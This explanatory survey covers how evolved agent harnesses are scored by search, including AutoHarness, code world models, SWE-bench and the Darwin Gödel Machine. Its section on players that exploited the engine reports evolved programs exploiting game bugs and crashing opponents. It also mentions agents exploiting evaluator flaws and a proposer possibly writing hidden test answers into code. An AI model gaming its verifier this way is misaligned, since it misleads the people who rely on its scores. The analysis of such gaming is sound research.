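# Game rules, hidden tests and validation accuracy as fitness signals for evolved agents

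## How evolved agents are scored

An evolved agent is an AI agent whose program was found by automatic search. *Agent* here means a large language model together with the program that calls it, gives it tools and acts on its output. That program is called the *harness* (or scaffold in some papers) and includes the prompts, control flow, tools and memory. Most of this research keeps the language model frozen and changes only the harness, since the same model can fail a task in one harness and complete it in another. Engineers have mostly improved harnesses by reading failed runs and patching the code. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress then depends on how many runs an engineer can read.

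A search automates the job by proposing many versions of the harness, called *candidates*, running them and keeping those that score best. The *verifier* is the procedure that runs a candidate and returns a verdict or a number. A candidate's *fitness* is the number the search uses to decide whether to keep it or develop it further. The choice of verifier therefore largely determines what kind of improvement a search can find.

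### The search loop

In an invented example, an agent has to read an email thread and give the date of the next meeting. There are five threads, and someone has written down the correct date for each. The first harness is a single prompt with the thread pasted under it. The agent answers correctly when an email names a date but often fails when the email says "next Tuesday".

The loop begins when a language model, called the proposer, receives the code of an existing candidate, the parent, and records of its runs. If the parent's failures cluster on relative dates, for example, the proposer might write a new version with a function that turns "next Tuesday" into a calendar date before the agent answers. Real searches produce similar edits. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that store long conversations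 and retrieve what a chatbot needs from them. Two of the programs scored 79.84% on questions about time. One converted relative dates itself, while the other left the conversion to the language model. When the researchers switched to a different model, the first program still scored 70.93%, but the second fell to 43.80%.

The next step is a *gate*, a pass-or-fail check that a candidate must pass before its score counts. For the email agent, this could be a single trial run to see whether the new code crashes. Ding and colleagues use a small trial like this and let the proposer repair errors within a fixed budget. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which evolves harnesses for business software, uses a stricter gate. The proposer picks one task that the new version should turn from a failure into a success, and a candidate that still fails that task goes no further.

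The verifier then runs the candidate on all five threads, twice each, and compares the answers with the correct dates. The parent had 6 of its 10 answers right and the new candidate has 8, so fitness rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The search stores the candidate in an archive with its score, its run records and a pointer to its parent. Some systems also store candidates that don't improve the score. Ding and colleagues, for example, keep every candidate they evaluate so that the search can later return to an older design.

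The simplest way to choose the next parent is to take the candidate with the highest score, but a search that does this can get stuck refining a design that won't lead to better ones. *GRAFT* (2026) uses tournament selection, a rule from genetic algorithms. It draws a few candidates at random and takes the fittest as one parent, does the same for a second parent, and has a language model combine the two programs. *HarnessFlow* (2026) chooses based on both a candidate's score and how many times the search has already built on it. The loop then repeats until the budget runs out.

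### From genetic programming to evolved agents

The loop is much older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, bred programs by random mutation and by exchanging pieces of code between high-scoring parents. Most random edits break a program, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with edits from a language model. Its system, FunSearch, evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and drew about a million samples from the model. Its best-known problem is to find the largest possible cap set, a set of grid points with no three on a line. The verifier is one short function that serves as both gate and fitness measure. It scores a valid set by its size and gives an invalid set no score, which eliminates the program that produced it. The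 search found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It uses thousands of samples instead of millions, and a single evaluation can take hours of computing. Other groups applied the method to agents themselves. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems a fixed agent writes new agents, and in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) a coding agent rewrites its own code.

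The meaning of a score changed when evolutionary search moved from mathematics to agents. Anyone can check that a cap set has 512 points, and the result holds however the search found it and however often it called the verifier. But an agent's score only estimates how well it will do on tasks that nobody has posed yet.

### The score as an average

Xia and colleagues write the estimate as a mean over tasks and runs:

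$$S(h) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, \tau_{x,j})$$

Here $h$ is the candidate, $D$ is the set of tasks that guides the search, $|D|$ is the number of tasks in it, and $k$ is the number of runs per task. The $j$-th run on task $x$ is $\tau_{x,j}$, and $r$ is the verifier's score for that run, between 0 and 1. In the email example, five tasks with two runs each give ten scores. Eight are 1 and two are 0, so the average is 0.8.

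Every term in the sum requires one complete run of the agent, with all its model calls, followed by the verifier's check. Xia and colleagues run their search on 120 legal tasks. Their starting harness uses 1.56 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, so evaluating a single candidate of that size takes about 187 million tokens even with one run per task. A harness evolved by a rival method used 3.82 million per run, or about 458 million for the whole set. A second run per task doubles the total, and the search repeats the evaluation for each candidate. Novikov and colleagues reduce the computation by testing candidates in stages of rising difficulty and dropping those that do poorly at any stage.

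The runs differ because a language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. One different token early on can lead the agent to another file or tool, which affects every later step. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an expense-claim task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not eliminate the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports at least as much variation at temperature 0 as above it, based on ten identical runs of each configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the infrastructure, because the machines do not carry out nominally identical computations in exactly the same way.

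So the improvement in the email example may be due to chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between 6 and 8 right answers out of 10 is about one standard error. More runs help slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. By contrast, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each evolved harness one run per task, to match the budget of the simpler methods they compared it with.

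### What the verifier observes

In a game, the verifier can be the engine, the program that enforces the rules. It checks each move against the current position and accepts or rejects it. The natural score is the *legal-move rate*, the share of a candidate's attempted moves that the engine accepts. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate to guide a search. Each game provides a verdict on every move, and nobody has to write down the right answers beforehand. If the engine has no bugs, its verdicts on legality are always correct, but they don't measure whether a legal move is a good one.

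Tests check a candidate's output. For example, after a candidate repairs a piece of software, the verifier runs the software and compares its behaviour with the expected behaviour. Often the whole run receives one verdict, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, so a long run may yield a single bit of information. The output need not be code. In one of the benchmarks that Esakkiraja and colleagues use, the verifier queries a database after the agent has worked on it to check whether the right records changed. Behaviour that no test covers does not affect the score.

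Accuracy is the share of a candidate's predictions that are correct. The verifier measures it by running the candidate on examples with known answers and counting the matches. *Executed validation accuracy* is accuracy measured this way on validation data, rather than accuracy the candidate predicts or reports for itself. Deciding whether a free-text answer matches takes some judgement. Ding and colleagues give the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer to another language model, which returns 1 or 0. A single correct prediction is weak evidence because it may be a lucky guess. Accuracy over many examples is informative, but only about future examples that resemble them.

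### Hidden tests and held-out data

*Hidden tests* are tests that the search uses to score candidates but that neither the agent nor the proposer can read, so neither can copy the expected answers into the code. The search runs these tests on each candidate in every round and keeps or drops the candidate based on the result. Data is held out from the search only if the search never uses it in any form. Researchers often use "held-out tests" for both hidden tests and tests that the search never uses.

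StarHarness (Esakkiraja and colleagues) has both protections, on different tasks. The proposer reads the runs and outcomes of the search tasks. It doesn't see the contents, runs or per-task results of the selection tasks, but StarHarness keeps a change only if it raises the mean score on those tasks, or ties it and improves a secondary measure. The holdout tasks are not used to propose changes or to decide which to keep.

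Each decision to keep or discard an edit carries a little information about the selection tasks into the harness. An edit that makes no real difference will often raise the score on a small set of tasks by chance, and the search keeps it when that happens. The search also keeps edits that help only with peculiarities of these particular tasks. After enough rounds, the harness may fit the hidden tasks quite closely, even though no one has read them.

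Naming data by its use is clearer than relying on each paper's labels. The *search set* is the tasks or data, hidden or not, whose scores guide the search. The *selection set* is used only once, to choose the final candidate. The *test set* is used only to report the result.

By these definitions, the selection tasks in StarHarness belong to the search set. Its headline gains of 20 to 35 percentage points are measured on the full benchmarks, including the tasks that guided the search. On the holdout tasks alone, the gains with the same model were still large, at 15.1 to 31.7 points. Ding and colleagues search on 20% of each benchmark and hold out the other 80%, but they use that 80% both to pick a winner from a shortlist and to report its accuracy, so their selection set and test set are the same. The best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the reported accuracy is probably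 a little high, though hardly by 11 points, the gap between their best program and the strongest baseline on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to guide the search and keeps the other 450 out of it. Wang and colleagues complain that several earlier methods made no such split and took their search signals from the same benchmark on which they reported final results.

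Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how much search scores and test scores can differ. They took programs whose public scores on programming-contest problems had risen and scored them again on the contest organisers' private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had risen, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

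## Legal moves as fitness

Language models often lose games by breaking the rules. Lou and colleagues open by reporting that illegal moves caused 78% of the chess losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, on Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025 for matches between language models. They cite Kaggle's website for the figure without naming the event. It can't come from the exhibition that opened the platform, because Flash lost its only match there 0–4, as Pinhata reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (2025), and no share of four losses comes to 78%. The Spectator also reported that most exhibition games ended in checkmate. The figure more likely comes from the full ranking, for which Google promised, in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, more than a hundred matches between every pair of models.

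Newer models do better. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, from early 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings, well above the 2.5 generation. ChessBench LLM, a site that lists chess games by language models, has a few games from 18 December 2025 in which both generations played a program that moves at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited all three of its games through illegal moves, while Gemini 3 Flash checkmated the program four times without making one. Frontier models still sometimes make illegal moves because they lose track of the board, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a July blog post by jonathan (2026). This evidence is second-hand, since the post relays another benchmark's findings through a summary that Claude wrote.

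A game engine is a good verifier for this problem. It checks each move immediately, so the search can use the exact move and position where an agent played illegally. It always gives the same result for the same move and position, so it adds no noise of its own. Because the check is ordinary code, a search can run it thousands of times on each candidate.

### How AutoHarness works

AutoHarness, which Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, searches for a harness that stops a language model from making illegal moves. The harness has two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the board as text and returns a move. `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns true or false. In the main version, the language model chooses the moves during play and `is_legal_action` checks them. If the function returns false, the harness prompts the model again with a warning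 that its last move was illegal. The paper also describes a version in which `propose_action` generates legal moves for the model to rank, and one in which `propose_action` plays the game without a language model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes both functions. The search then runs each candidate in 10 parallel copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps each, and restarts any game that ends. During the search, `propose_action` chooses the moves without model calls, and one candidate can receive up to 10,000 legality checks. A run stops at the first illegal move or crash. The search samples at most five of the failed steps, and a critic component combines their error messages. Flash then revises the code using a prompt that contains the failed positions, the errors and the old code.

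If `is_legal_action` accepted a move that the engine rejected, Flash revises both `is_legal_action` and `propose_action`, because both were wrong. If `is_legal_action` correctly rejected the move, Flash revises only `propose_action`.

A candidate's fitness is its legal-move rate. The search stores candidates in a tree, with each revision attached to the program it came from, and chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling. This method is used for bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown odds. AutoHarness takes the idea from REx, a 2024 method for repairing code. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) explains that REx treats each program as a slot machine and each attempt to revise it as a pull. For each program, the search keeps a probability distribution for how likely a revision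 is to succeed. It draws one random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest draw.

The distributions in REx are Beta distributions that *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes as informed by the pass rate. In its usual form, the rule is

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(1 + C h,\; 1 + C(1-h) + n\big)$$

where $h$ is the program's score (here the legal-move rate), $n$ is the number of revisions of it that have failed to produce a fully correct program, and $C$ is a weight on the score. The average draw is $(1 + Ch)/(2 + C + n)$. AutoHarness sets $C$ to 1. A new program with a legal-move rate of 0.9 then has an average draw of 0.63, and one with a rate of 0.5 has an average of 0.5. After four failed revisions the better program's average falls to 0.27, and the search will usually try the other one.

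A larger $C$ keeps the search on high scorers for longer. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of search with $C$ set to 5. Its appendix gives the second parameter as $1 + (1-C)h$, which would be negative for any score $h$ above 0.25, so the formula is probably a misprint.

### Results in 145 games

Lou and colleagues tested AutoHarness on 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, after excluding nine in which players communicate in free text. Some games listed the available moves with the board, and they deleted these lists so that the harness could not copy a legal move. The search ended when the legal-move rate reached 1.0 or time ran out. Each finished harness then played 10 new runs of 1,000 steps, and all 145 made only legal moves.

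The search took an average of 14.5 iterations across the 32 games that the researchers later used for full matches, and 19 of those games needed fewer than ten. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. The number of iterations seems to depend a good deal on luck. Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a piece across to the far edge, took 2 iterations on the standard board and 136 on a smaller one.

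In the full matches, Flash chose the moves and the harness checked them. Flash played 16 two-player games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that had no harness. They played 40 matches of each game and took turns going first. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. If we treat the 640 matches as independent, the lead is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Flash came out ahead in only 9 of the 16 games. Against Flash without a harness, Flash with the harness won 64.8% of the matches and came out ahead in 12 of the 16 games.

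In 16 single-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. Two games account for about two-thirds of the rise. In Peg Jump, a solitaire puzzle, the legal-move rate went from 68% to 98% and the reward from 0.325 to 0.782. In Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, the reward went from 0.688 to 1.000. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since each game's average comes from only 20 matches. In Lights Out, the reward rose by 0.11 even though Flash had made no illegal moves without the harness, and in Bandit it fell from 0.398 to 0.208.

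A model that already follows the rules has less to gain from a harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when set to reason at length, made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 single-player games without one, but 22% of its moves in Peg Jump were illegal.

### Scoring legality and reward together

A search for legal moves alone can produce a strong player if the language model supplies the strategy. The version of AutoHarness that plays without a language model has no such help, so Lou and colleagues add the game's reward to the score:

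$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program makes an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes only at the end of a game. A program that plays legally but receives no reward therefore scores 0.5.

The constant lets the search select for legal play before any program wins. If the score were just $r$, a program that lost legally and one that broke the rules would both get 0, so the score would not separate them even though the first is closer to a working player. Searches over coding agents use validity gates for a similar purpose.

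The constant also makes the penalty for an illegal move large. Suppose the search averages $H$ over many games, and a program finishes a share $q$ of them without an illegal move. If it earns the full reward in all of those games, its average is $q$. A program that plays perfectly in 40% of its games and makes one illegal move in each of the others therefore averages 0.4, while a program that always plays legally and always loses averages 0.5.

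Once all the moves are legal, the same formula halves every difference in reward. Doubling the reward from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the score only from 0.6 to 0.7. Thompson sampling at $C = 1$ chooses between programs with these two scores almost evenly, so the search can revise a legal but poor design many times before switching to another.

The search nevertheless found good policies. It ran for an average of 89.4 iterations, with a limit of 256, and reached an average score of 0.939. If every move was legal, that score corresponds to an average reward of about 0.88. In the evaluation the policies earned 0.870, only slightly less than during the search.

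| Player in 16 single-player games | Average reward | Matches per game |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy, no language model | 0.870 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with evolved checker | 0.745 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 | 10 |

The policies' lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is less clear than the averages suggest. They did better in three games, worse in five and tied in the other eight. Their higher average comes mostly from Peg Jump (1.00 against 0.43) and the Fifteen Puzzle (0.60 against 0.18). The search also ran for many iterations on each game, while GPT-5.2 had no practice. However, the GPT-5.2 evaluations cost about $640, while the policies are short Python programs that cost almost nothing to run.

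Lou and colleagues did not try to evolve policies for two-player games. A good move in these games depends on the opponent's replies, so the program would have to look ahead, which requires a model of the game's rules.

### Learning the complete rules

Lehrach and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AutoHarness, had already built agents of this kind. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game and the records of five games, and asked it to write a playable copy in Python, which they call a code world model. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the functions such a program needs. Besides listing the legal moves, they calculate the position after a move, identify whose turn it is, assign the payoffs at the end and determine what each player can see.

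The agent then chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method that simulates many continuations of the game and favours the moves that lead to good results. Lehrach and colleagues run 1,000 simulations per move and use no language model during play.

The game is still the verifier, but the score is now *transition accuracy*, the share of tests the program passes. For each step in the recorded games, the system generates tests that compare the program's predictions with what happened, including the next position, the rewards and which moves were legal. The search revises the program until it passes every test or the budget of 500 model calls runs out.

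In the five games with no hidden information, the search needed between 2 and 17 calls on average, and accuracy on 10,000 fresh transitions was above 99.9%. The resulting agents won all 600 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro in backgammon, Connect Four and an invented chess variant. Many of these wins are weak evidence of planning ability, since Pro forfeited all 200 backgammon games and 189 of the 200 chess games through invalid moves. In Connect Four it forfeited only 3 of 200, so nearly all the other wins in that game must have come from planning.

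Gin rummy, whose rules include a scoring phase with several steps, was too hard for the search. It used all 500 calls and reached an accuracy of only about 75% on fresh transitions. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against the same planner with the true rules. It still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Pro forfeited at least 99% of the games between them.

Lou and colleagues argue that for complex games a full model of the rules takes more work than the task requires and doesn't use the language model's own strategic ability. Gin rummy supports the first point, since a program that only checks moves can ignore most of the scoring. But a full model can also be tested more strictly. The recorded games list the legal moves at every step, so the tests can catch a program that leaves one out, which the legal-move rate in AutoHarness cannot do.

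### Weak play and wrongly refused moves

An agent can make only legal moves and still play terribly. The random program on ChessBench LLM would receive the highest possible fitness because all its moves are legal, yet Gemini 3 Flash checkmated it in as few as eight moves. Lou and colleagues partly make up for this in their revision prompt, where they ask Flash to think about how far the game has progressed and to avoid running in loops, although neither affects the fitness of the main version.

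A checker can also fail less obviously, by rejecting legal moves. For example, a chess checker might handle every ordinary move correctly but always reject castling. Every move it accepts is legal, so the agent's legal-move rate is 100%, but the agent can never castle. The rate measures the checker's precision (the share of accepted moves that are legal) but not its recall (the share of legal moves that it accepts).

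The revision rules in AutoHarness leave the same gap. They cover the two cases in which the engine rejects a move, but not the case in which the checker rejects a move that the engine accepts. Taken literally, they would even allow a checker that always returns false. That checker would correctly reject every illegal move from `propose_action`, so Flash would revise only `propose_action`. Once that function made only legal moves, the legal-move rate would reach 1.0 and the search would stop without fixing the checker. The prompts and function descriptions in the paper's appendix don't add a test for wrongly rejected moves either.

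An agent whose checker rejected every move could hardly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the match results rule out that extreme. But they would not reveal a checker that rejects one uncommon type of move. For some games, this would be easy to test directly. TextArena's chess board originally came with a list of all valid moves, which Lou and colleagues hid from the candidates. The verifier could keep the list and count how many of those moves the checker rejects.

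### Positions the search never reaches

Even the finding that the harnesses make no illegal moves is weaker than it looks, because 10,000 steps cover few of the positions that can arise in a game like chess. If each step had an independent chance $p$ of an illegal move, the chance of seeing none in $N$ steps would be $(1-p)^N$. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make this less than 5%. That leaves

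$$p \le \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} \quad \text{for } N = 10{,}000.$$

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives the general bound as $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. If an agent makes 40 moves in a game, an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce an illegal move in about 1.2% of games. The true error rate may well be zero, but the test can't show that it is below 3 in 10,000.

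Real steps are not independent, since each position depends on the one before. Treating whole games as the independent unit gives the same limit of about 1.2% if the test games also last 40 moves, because 10,000 steps then make 250 games. With longer games the limit is higher, because the same number of steps covers fewer games. During the search, a run ends at the first illegal move, so an early mistake hides any that would have come later.

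The bound also applies only to positions and moves like those in the test, and actual play differed. In the single-player matches, where Flash chose the moves, the agent with the checker made illegal moves in 7 of the 16 games. The worst rate was 3.4% of moves, in the Fifteen Puzzle, which is more than a hundred times the bound even though that game had a perfect score in the test. The paper's statement that the harness prevents all illegal moves is therefore true of the test runs but not of the matches.

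Lou and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that Flash attempts moves that `propose_action` would never make, so the search never tested the checker on them. The evolved policies fit this explanation, because `propose_action` makes their moves in the matches as it did in the search, and their legal-move rate stayed at 100% in all 16 games.

Code world models have the same weakness, and Aguilar Martín measured how serious it can be. The experiment adds one rule to the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues. If neither side has lost its general after 100 moves, counting both sides, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of including none that the rule decides, in which case a program that omits the rule can pass every test.

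Aguilar Martín asked a language model 20 times to write the game from a description that left the rule out. Nine of the programs passed the accuracy test. Agents that planned with those nine won 34.5% of their games against an opponent with the true rules, when an even match would give about 50%. Some of the loss probably came from other flaws in the programs, since agents that planned with a handwritten program lacking only this rule won 40.4%.

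Choosing better positions can expose such errors with less testing than adding more random ones. Aguilar Martín also built Beacon, a small game with hidden information, in which a faulty program passed a test on 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a competent planner revealed the fault. AutoHarness could similarly test the checker on moves that Flash attempts in real games, but that would require a model call for every move, and much of the method's low cost comes from avoiding those calls.

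### Players that exploited the engine

A search for legal moves optimises against the engine's code, including its bugs, so it will count a move as legal if the engine wrongly accepts it. The clearest historical cases of programs exploiting such bugs come from searches that rewarded winning or scoring points, which reward loopholes more strongly. Current agents also exploit flaws in their evaluators.

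*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a tournament from a 1997 graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin, in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network that evolved to win many games by immediately playing a very distant square. The rules allowed this move, so a legality check would have passed it. The opposing programs enlarged their copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

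In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games, using the game's points as fitness. In Q*bert, where the player jumps between platforms to complete a level, one network learned to repeatedly lure an enemy into jumping off the edge with it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points to win it back, whereas Lehman and colleagues describe a bug in which the game fails to count the lost life.

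Another Q*bert solution clearly exploited a bug. After completing the first level, the player jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The best previous result, according to Lehman and colleagues, was around 24,000. The player used only joystick inputs that the game allowed. However, the same network ended with a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs with different starting conditions.

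## Hidden tests as fitness

Most software has no engine to evaluate an agent's work step by step, but much of it has tests. A test checks what the code does, not how it looks, so a candidate can solve a problem in a way nobody anticipated.

Developers have already written many of these tests. They often add one when they fix a bug, to catch the bug if it returns, and public code repositories store these tests with the fixes. Turning this material into tasks has become cheap. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system that automatically built 269 valid tasks from 671 reported issues, at an average cost of $0.045 per task.

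A search can also hide the tests from its candidates. A coding agent can work from the bug report alone, unlike a chess program, which has to know the rules that the engine enforces.

### How SWE-bench scores a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where users report problems as *issues* and developers propose changes to the code as *pull requests*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that developers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then removed any whose code didn't install or whose tests didn't run as expected, which left 2,294 tasks.

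In one task, the web framework Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The developers' fix changes the end of two text patterns from `$` to `\Z`, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. A test that expects Django to reject such a name fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is a *fail-to-pass* test. A test that expects Django to accept an ordinary name passes both times and is a *pass-to-pass* test. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them before and after the developers' fix, and dropped any task without a fail-to-pass test.

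The agent receives the issue and the old code, and produces a patch. The verifier then installs a fresh copy of the old code, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. With $F$ for the fail-to-pass tests and $P$ for the pass-to-pass tests, the score is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F \text{ and } P \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A patch that can't be applied scores 0, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official service runs every patch on a fixed copy of the project in a standard container, so that repeated evaluations of the same patch give the same result. Most of the noise in an agent's score therefore comes from the agent.

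Some of the original tasks were unfair, for example because the issue left out something the tests required. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified. Other groups have extended the design to more programming languages and to issues that include images, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

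### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, uses these tasks to calculate fitness. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version on a benchmark instead.

The search starts from one simple agent with a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes the change in its own code, producing a new agent. A new agent that can still edit code enters the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents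 could still edit code.

The search picks parents at random, with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $s$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent with no children that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for one that solves 20%, so the search picks it about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below that of the untried weaker one. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, although it only reflects how often the search has built on an agent, not whether the agent does anything new.

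Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can edit code at all, and those that pass attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 tasks cost $350, or about $6 each. At that price, running all 80 new agents on 200 tasks would cost about $93,000, whereas the whole search cost about $22,000.

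The saving comes with some wrong rejections. If we treat the tasks as independent draws, an agent that would solve 45% of all tasks has about a one in four chance of solving 40% or less of the first 60. The search would then never run it on the larger set, although it would stay in the archive and could still have children.

### Results and ablations

On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 20.0% of tasks, and the best evolved agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks it ran on. OpenHands, the best verified open-source agent designed by people at the time, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By February 2026, the best reported score on the benchmark was 80.9%, according to OpenAI.

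The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini as the model. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. If the best agent again solved 19 of the 50 search tasks in the full run, it solved about 29% of the other 175, roughly twice the starting agent's rate.

Many of the evolved changes were improvements a human engineer might make. Changes to the editor let it display a range of lines and replace a single piece of text. The best SWE-bench agent also checked its own patch, and could try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files. Two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

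Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the method to see which parts mattered.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters. Without it, a bad change carries over to every later agent, and on Polyglot the search made no progress. The evidence for the other two parts is weaker. On SWE-bench, the full method scored 11 points higher than the version in which the starting agent makes every change, a gap of about two standard errors with 200 tasks. On Polyglot, it solved only five more tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats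 of the reduced versions. The costs also differed, since a SWE-bench run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full method.

The tests in this search are only partly hidden. The agent can't see them while it works on a task, but o1 reads both the tests and their results when it proposes a change. In principle, o1 could write the expected answers into the next agent. Zhang and colleagues tell o1 not to propose changes for a particular issue or repository, and they found no sign of memorised tests when they inspected the logs and code. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, and memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain that score, which was twice the starting agent's. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system of the same kind that avoids the problem by withholding the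 tests and their results from the agents during evolution.

### Turning test results into a score

SWE-bench gives no partial credit on a task, but an agent's fitness is an average over many tasks. When the search is for one program that must pass one set of tests, there is no such average to guide it. Google's AlphaEvolve user guides recommend building a graded score from the tests themselves.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides the evaluator's work into three stages. *Validation* checks that the code compiles and is safe to run. *Verification* runs the tests and calculates the share that pass. *Evaluation* measures how well a correct program performs, such as its speed or, for an agent's harness, its accuracy on validation data. A program that fails validation receives a score such as −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores the program. Google Cloud's *Logical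 architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* suggests a score of −10¹² and skipping the remaining stages to save computing.

The guides don't prescribe an exact formula. One that fits their description is

$$f = \begin{cases} -10^{12} & \text{if validation fails} \\ v - 1 & \text{if the program passes a share } v < 1 \text{ of the tests} \\ g & \text{if it passes all of them} \end{cases}$$

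where $g$ is the measured performance, scaled so that it is never negative. A fast program that gives wrong answers then can't outrank a slow one that gives right answers. If there is no performance to measure, $v$ alone can be the score, so a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8.

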